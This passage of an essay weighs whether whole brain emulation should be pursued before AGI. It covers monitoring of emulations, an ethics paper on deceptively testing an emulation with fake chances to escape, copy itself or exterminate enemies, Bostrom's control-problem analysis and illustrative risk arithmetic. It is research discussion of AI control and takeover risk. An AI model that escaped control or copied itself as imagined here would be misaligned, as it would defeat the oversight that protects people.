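Wong also replies that copies would be no smarter than the original. A hundred clones of someone who doesn't understand nuclear physics still don't understand it, and if one of them learned it, the others would not. Copying doesn't make any single mind more capable, but a hundred people can do far more than one, especially if each studies a different subject. And if one clone did master nuclear physics, the operator could copy that clone. Wong's stronger argument is that large numbers of copies would be expensive.

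The last reply is that a determined bad actor would attract attention by using extraordinary amounts of power and buying suspicious quantities of hardware. Wong makes an exception for anyone based in one of the world's few super data centres, which the post describes as constantly monitored. This is the best of the three replies, at least for early emulations. At the memo's central figure of $40,000 an hour each, 1,000 emulations would cost nearly $1 billion a day. A single emulation would be much easier to hide, because it would need only about 0.05% of the chips projected for the end of 2026. Monitoring would also help little if the bad actor owned the data centre or ran the government that was supposed to inspect it.

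None of this justifies near-certainty. Wong concedes that nobody yet understands how speeding up a digital brain would affect the person, and concludes that there is nothing to fear as long as people remain intelligent and vigilant. This conclusion makes safety depend on good oversight, a weaker claim than the one in the title.

### The moral cost of control

Effective oversight could still be wrong if it means mistreating the emulation. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) makes this case through the story of Emma, an emulation that a fictional company called OpenMind builds from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To find out what Emma really wants, OpenMind repeatedly tricks her into believing that she has escaped, and gives her fake opportunities to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. If she chooses badly, the engineers erase her memory, adjust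 her mind and test her again. They use fear and anxiety to eliminate unwanted thoughts. For office work, they restart her in a state where she believes she has just come back from a nice holiday.

The two philosophers identify ten wrongs in OpenMind's treatment of Emma. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, and makes her suffer. It also deceives, brainwashes and spies on her, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities, and denies her any political voice. There may also be harms unique to such a mind that humans cannot imagine.

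OpenMind might answer that Emma's life is good on balance, and that without the safety tests it would never have created her. Bradley and Saad respond with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Someone who punches a colleague cannot justify it by pointing out that they once supported the colleague's pay rise. A pleasant life for later Emmas also doesn't benefit the ones the company has already deleted.

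Asking Emma to agree doesn't solve the problem either. She cannot consent in advance to the process that gives her the ability to consent, and she cannot give informed consent to tests that work only if she doesn't know about them. Doubts about whether she is conscious do little to justify OpenMind's treatment of her. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to assign a probability of at least 50% to her being conscious and having moral interests. They argue that even a 1% chance of interests comparable to a human's would call for justification, because the process involves so many copies and years of experience.

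Emma differs somewhat from the emulations Koene has in mind because she is a composite with no earlier life, so her makers have to give her values. A faithful copy of one person would already have values, which would avoid much of the brainwashing. That person could also agree before the scan to a programme of tests, including deceptive ones. This would weaken the objection about consent, though the emulation might later change its mind. The generic emulations that Schons expects to come first would be more like Emma.

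The moral harm therefore depends on how strong the original argument for trust is. Operators would need little of this treatment if they had good reason to trust an emulation, but would otherwise be tempted to use most of it.

Bradley and Saad extend their argument to advanced successors of today's AI models, so it does not by itself favour AGI over emulation. They think a more human-like system is more likely to have moral interests and to suffer wrongs that people would recognise, while a less human-like one is more likely to suffer in ways nobody notices. An emulation's resemblance to humans makes it easier to trust, but it also makes harsh control harder to justify. Bradley and Saad do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible, but they want developers to delay such systems until these problems are dealt with. They also tentatively suggest legal protections, and taxes on uses that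 would count as mistreatment if the system has moral interests.

Carboncopies' *Ethics Framework* addresses some of the same questions. Its four themes are personal identity, moral status, access and global justice, and safety and oversight. It asks whether an emulation that works like a biological brain has interests that deserve moral consideration, and who is responsible for its wellbeing. It also calls for safety review, transparency and accountability, with oversight in place before anyone needs it. The foundation says people must answer these questions before the technology matures, and it invites public comment on the framework, which it calls a living document. The framework's summary gives no specific rules on when an operator may deceive, reset, copy or delete an emulation.

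Such rules would depend partly on the framework's first theme, personal identity. An agreement made before the scan might carry over to the emulation if it is the same person as the original, but if it is a new person, somebody else made that agreement. Back-ups, which Carboncopies lists as a safety benefit, raise a similar difficulty. Bradley and Saad argue that saving extra versions of Emma would reduce the risk of wrongful destruction only by increasing wrongful creation, and somebody would still have to decide what eventually happens to each version.

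## Should emulation be pursued before AGI? Bostrom's analysis and the dispute over it

Even if emulations would be trustworthy, trying to build them before AGI could be a mistake. The attempt might produce some other kind of AI, and a world with emulations would still face AGI built from scratch later. Nick Bostrom weighed these problems in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), and later writers have mostly argued about the same points.

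### Bostrom's analysis

Katja Grace summarised the chapter in *Superintelligence 27* (2015), part of her online reading group on the book. Bostrom considered three possible benefits of emulation and had doubts about each. First, people understand human minds better than they understand AI, but they know much less about how a modified emulation would behave, and designers could make an AI easy to understand. Second, emulations might inherit human values, but this could require a more accurate copy than profitable work does, and humans often aren't very nice. Third, takeoff might be slower, which would leave more time to keep control, but would also make it more likely that many agents share power, a multipolar outcome that Bostrom thought was bad.

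Grace doubted that takeoff would be slower at all, because progress in emulation might be unusually abrupt. One plausible reason is that an emulation could be nearly useless until the last piece was in place.

Bostrom's biggest worry about emulation research was that it would produce neuromorphic AI first. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he predicted that emulation projects would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. He compared building neuromorphic AI to passing an exam by copying a classmate, since its builders could succeed without understanding what they had built. He preferred a mathematical approach, in which designers work from first principles and might prove theorems about how the system will behave.

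That preference matters less now. Developers only partly understand how the leading AI systems they train today work, so de novo AI has lost much of the advantage Bostrom hoped it would have over neuromorphic AI.

He also pointed out that emulation would not remove the risk from superintelligence built from scratch, which would probably arrive later. This second transition might be milder than if AI had come first. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so the new AI would have less of a lead over them, and it is probably easier to control something only a little smarter than its controllers. The leading emulation project might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without much interference. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on total risk was unclear.

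Promoting emulation therefore looks better to people who doubt that humans can solve the control problem, which is how to keep superintelligent AI safe. It also appeals more to those who worry less about neuromorphic AI, a second transition and a multipolar outcome, or who want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late. The case is stronger if emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, presumably because a push could then change which came first. Bostrom added that anyone who counts only the interests of people alive today has a reason to favour speed, since advanced technology might save those people from dying. Carboncopies gives much the same reason for wanting emulation soon.

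Koene shares some of these views. In 2012 he expected emulation to make a sudden takeoff less likely, and in 2019 he pointed out the danger that the research would help AI developers. But his plan for safety relies on a balance among many agents of similar ability, which is roughly the multipolar outcome that Bostrom wanted to avoid.

Bostrom and Koene also disagree about whether human minds can keep pace with AI. Bostrom thought the most attractive route might be to improve biological intelligence first, through genetic engineering and better institutions, so that more competent people would oversee the arrival of AI. He said this would not let humans keep up with machines, because machine hardware has far higher limits than any biological brain. Koene could agree, since this is a reason to move minds onto machine hardware. The second transition is a better objection to Koene's plan, because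 a mind with a human design might fall behind AI on any hardware.

### The comparison in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations interact. Suppose that de novo AI will arrive first unless somebody makes a push for emulation, and that it carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Emulation carries a 5% risk, and if the world survives that, the second transition carries a further 10%. The total risk with emulation first is

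5% + 95% × 10% = 14.5%

This is lower than 20% only because the example assumes that emulations would halve the risk from de novo AI. If emulations handled de novo AI no better than humans, the total risk would be 5% + 95% × 20% = 24%, which is higher than the risk without emulation. With the other numbers unchanged, the risk from the second transition must be below about 16% for emulation to be worthwhile.

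Now suppose that the push sometimes yields neuromorphic AI instead, with a total risk of 30%. If q is the chance of this happening, the push breaks even when

(1 − q) × 14.5% + q × 30% = 20%

which gives q ≈ 35%. Above that, it does more harm than good.

If de novo AI arrives first anyway, the risk stays at 20%. But an effort that is unlikely to produce emulation first can still increase the risk. With a 5% chance of producing emulation first, a 10% chance of producing neuromorphic AI first and an 85% chance of changing nothing, the total risk rises to 20.7%. On these numbers, the effort helps only if it is at least about 1.8 times as likely to produce emulation first as neuromorphic AI first.

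### Would emulations handle the second transition better?

In her talk for MIRI, Salamon treated emulation as an unstable stage, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. She thought the world would end up with permanent totalitarian rule, a controlled takeoff, an uncontrolled takeoff or human extinction, and asked whether emulation would make a good outcome more likely.

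She thought it probably would. Developers could prepare safety measures before the first emulation existed, because they already know roughly how people behave. They could also test saved states repeatedly, as Shulman proposed, and give each emulation a narrow role, though she accepted that moral objections might rule this out. Emulations might take a longer view because they could live indefinitely, and they would already have lived through one radical change. Faster hardware makes dangerous AI easier to build without giving biological humans more time to think, but it would give emulations more time because they would speed up along with their computers.

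Eth (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* by comparing de novo AGI, neuromorphic AGI and emulation. Eth plotted expected safety against similarity to a human brain as a J-shaped curve, with neuromorphic AGI at the bottom and emulation at the top. Safety falls at first because borrowing a little from the brain makes a system messier and harder to align. It rises again only when the system is similar enough to contain human values such as compassion.

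Eth placed a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between the two, so the generic emulations Schons expects first would be less safe than a copy of a well-chosen person.

Eth thought the second transition would be more dangerous than the arrival of emulation, but that emulations could make that transition safer. People would probably want to emulate someone intelligent and ethical, psychologists could screen the emulation, and emulations could give an AI far more examples of human judgement to learn from. Eth argued that if a team of such emulations could not build a safe AGI, biological humans would be even less likely to.

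This is a good argument if a careful group stays in charge, but competition could undermine it. Eth drew on Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy where emulations do almost all the work. Hanson expected most emulations to be smarter, more patient and more law-abiding than most people today, and better prepared for disasters. But employers would select them for profitability rather than ethics, and Eth acknowledged that firms under such competition might treat AI safeguards as a luxury.

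Cost is another problem, at least at first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, which djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, estimates that an hour of work by an early emulation would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior knowledge worker. The price of one emulated safety researcher would therefore cover at least 40 biological ones.

### Would the research produce brain-like AI first?

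Emulation can come before brain-like AI only if researchers can copy a brain without learning how to build something like it. At the 2019 workshop, Koene and Sandberg discussed whether the neuroscience behind emulation would speed up AI, and concluded that it might not help much. Wiley suggests this may be because emulation depends more on understanding and reproducing the low-level workings of neurons than on knowledge of the brain's algorithms, which could well speed up AI.

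Koene weakened this argument two years later, when he said on the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 103 Randal Koene and Ken Hayworth* (2021) that his views had shifted somewhat. He might once have stressed that anyone who knew the underlying mechanisms and scanned enough of the brain could assemble a working copy without understanding everything about it. He now called that a bit naive, because it assumes that researchers have collected the right data and chosen the right model, and they would have to test both. To check a model of someone's hippocampus, they would need to know how a human hippocampus works before they could test whether the model matched that person's. Koene still thought they could emulate an individual without understanding everything about that individual.

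Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, concluded that AGI would come first, a conclusion Koene did not draw. Byrnes argues that if scientists understood the brain's learning algorithms well enough to validate an emulation, they would also know enough to write an AGI that used similar algorithms, and somebody would probably do so before the emulation was finished. He also thinks emulation is much harder than building AGI.

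*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) explains why. In one example, certain neurons in a nursing mother fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. Researchers knew exactly what behaviour they wanted to explain, but took decades to reproduce it in a model built from individual cells. Part of the answer was that the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. An AGI designer who wanted the same behaviour could just write a rule that produces a pulse every few minutes. In another example, neurons involved in learning to avoid a food keep a chemical trace of a new taste for hours. An experimenter who recorded only the previous few seconds of activity could not make sense of the data.

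Koene's statement supports Byrnes's conclusion but does not prove it. Researchers could know enough about the hippocampus to test a model of it without knowing how a whole brain produces general intelligence. Still, the tests would have to cover learning and memory, the abilities an AGI designer would most want to copy.

Byrnes would welcome an emulation that nobody understood and that broke if anyone tampered with it, because people could run many fast copies of someone kind and clever without being able to build anything worse. But he expects a real emulation to consist of readable code, which others could modify. They might give it a cortex ten times larger or replace its drives with a single wish to raise a company's share price. He therefore thinks a period with emulations but no other brain-like AGI would last a couple of years at most. djbinder expects early emulations to run at about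 five times human speed at most, so two years would give each one ten years to work on safety, compared with 4,000 years in Salamon's example.

Byrnes nevertheless favours mapping a human connectome. He thinks this is the slow, expensive step toward emulation, and it would come first whether or not researchers then try to understand the brain. He also expects it to help safety more than AI developers. A map of the cortex would mostly show what a brain has learned and would reveal little about how it learns. But the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised circuits behind innate drives, and a map could help researchers find those that produce compassion.

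Eth proposed favouring emulation by developing tiny probes that measure activity inside the cells of a living brain. Eth thought emulation would probably need such probes and neuromorphic AI might not, so better probes would help emulation more. They would also help neuromorphic AI relative to de novo AI, but Eth expected emulation and neuromorphic AI to arrive close together, so a small push would be more likely to change which of those two came first. If Byrnes is right, the two would not arrive close together, and better probes would mainly give AI designers a clearer view of how the brain learns.

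A more sweeping objection is that emulation research does net harm by default, because solving half the problem would be worse than solving none of it. A complete emulation has to learn and form new ideas over weeks, so researchers would have powerful partial models of the brain well before they had a complete one. AI developers could enlarge these models and use machine learning to supply the missing parts. Secrecy would be unlikely to prevent this, because the project would need many people and many years. Emulation researchers would be tempted to fill gaps in the same way, but it is much easier to train a system to be competent than to make it think like a human. The result might seem human for half a minute and then start to behave in alien ways.

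Such leaks seem to have been small so far. djbinder estimates that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of progress in AI, and that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by roughly a day. But this estimate is for a modest investment, and neuroscience may have contributed little because it is still at an early stage. The objection is much stronger against a large programme that comes close to success, which is the only kind that could achieve emulation before AGI.

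### Does the plan now depend on a pause?

De novo AI is now far ahead of emulation. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes about half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Schons does not expect a well-validated emulation of even a fly before 2029. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and the trend may not last, but AI progress would have to slow enormously for human emulation to catch up by the late 2040s.

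Bostrom's condition that emulation and AI arrive close together in time therefore no longer seems to hold. In the numerical example, if emulation were pushed today, de novo AI would most likely arrive first and the risk would stay at 20%.

djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and thinks emulation would still take about another year even with superintelligent help. AI could speed up the analysis, but someone would still have to grow and test neurons, validate the method on mice and scan a human brain. Six months might be possible if everything worked first time and the project spent around $10 billion on equipment. By then, djbinder argues, purpose-built AI would be cheaper and more capable at almost any mental work, so emulations could matter only during a global moratorium on further AI development.

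The post's cost-effectiveness estimate starts from such a moratorium. Suppose emulation takes T = 12 months to build and the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. Money that brings emulation forward by Δ months makes a difference only if the moratorium survives to month T and then collapses within the next Δ months. The probability of that is about

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

which is highest when h = 1/T. djbinder estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months, which gives a probability of 0.9% at best, and takes 0.3% as more realistic. There is then a 1% chance that the world has a moratorium and that emulations are useful in it. If they arrive in time, they reduce existential risk, the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, by ten percentage points. The result is

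0.3% × 1% × 10% = 0.0003%

or three chances in a million. A smaller investment of $10 million does about five times better per dollar.

The 1% and the ten points are guesses, and a tenfold error in either would change the answer tenfold. The estimate also leaves out any harm emulations might do. But nearly all the benefit would depend on a moratorium, whatever numbers were used.

A pause that began before AGI would have to last about two decades, even on Schons's optimistic estimate, but a year or two might be enough after AGI, because the AGI could do much of the work. Salamon raised a version of this idea, in which a partly controlled AGI builds emulations that then build a more sophisticated AGI. But people would have to trust de novo AI with the most delicate parts of the project, including checking whether the copy was accurate, and they would already have taken some of the risk that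 emulation was meant to avoid.

A pause would also make leaks from emulation research more serious. A few ideas from neuroscience make little difference while AI companies are advancing quickly on their own, but during a pause those ideas could become one of the main remaining sources of progress. Governments would then have to decide whether to restrict emulation research too. Exempting it might weaken the pause, while banning it would leave emulation no closer when the pause ended. They could allow connectome mapping and restrict work on the brain's learning algorithms, but Koene's statement on the podcast suggests that nobody could validate an emulation without that work.
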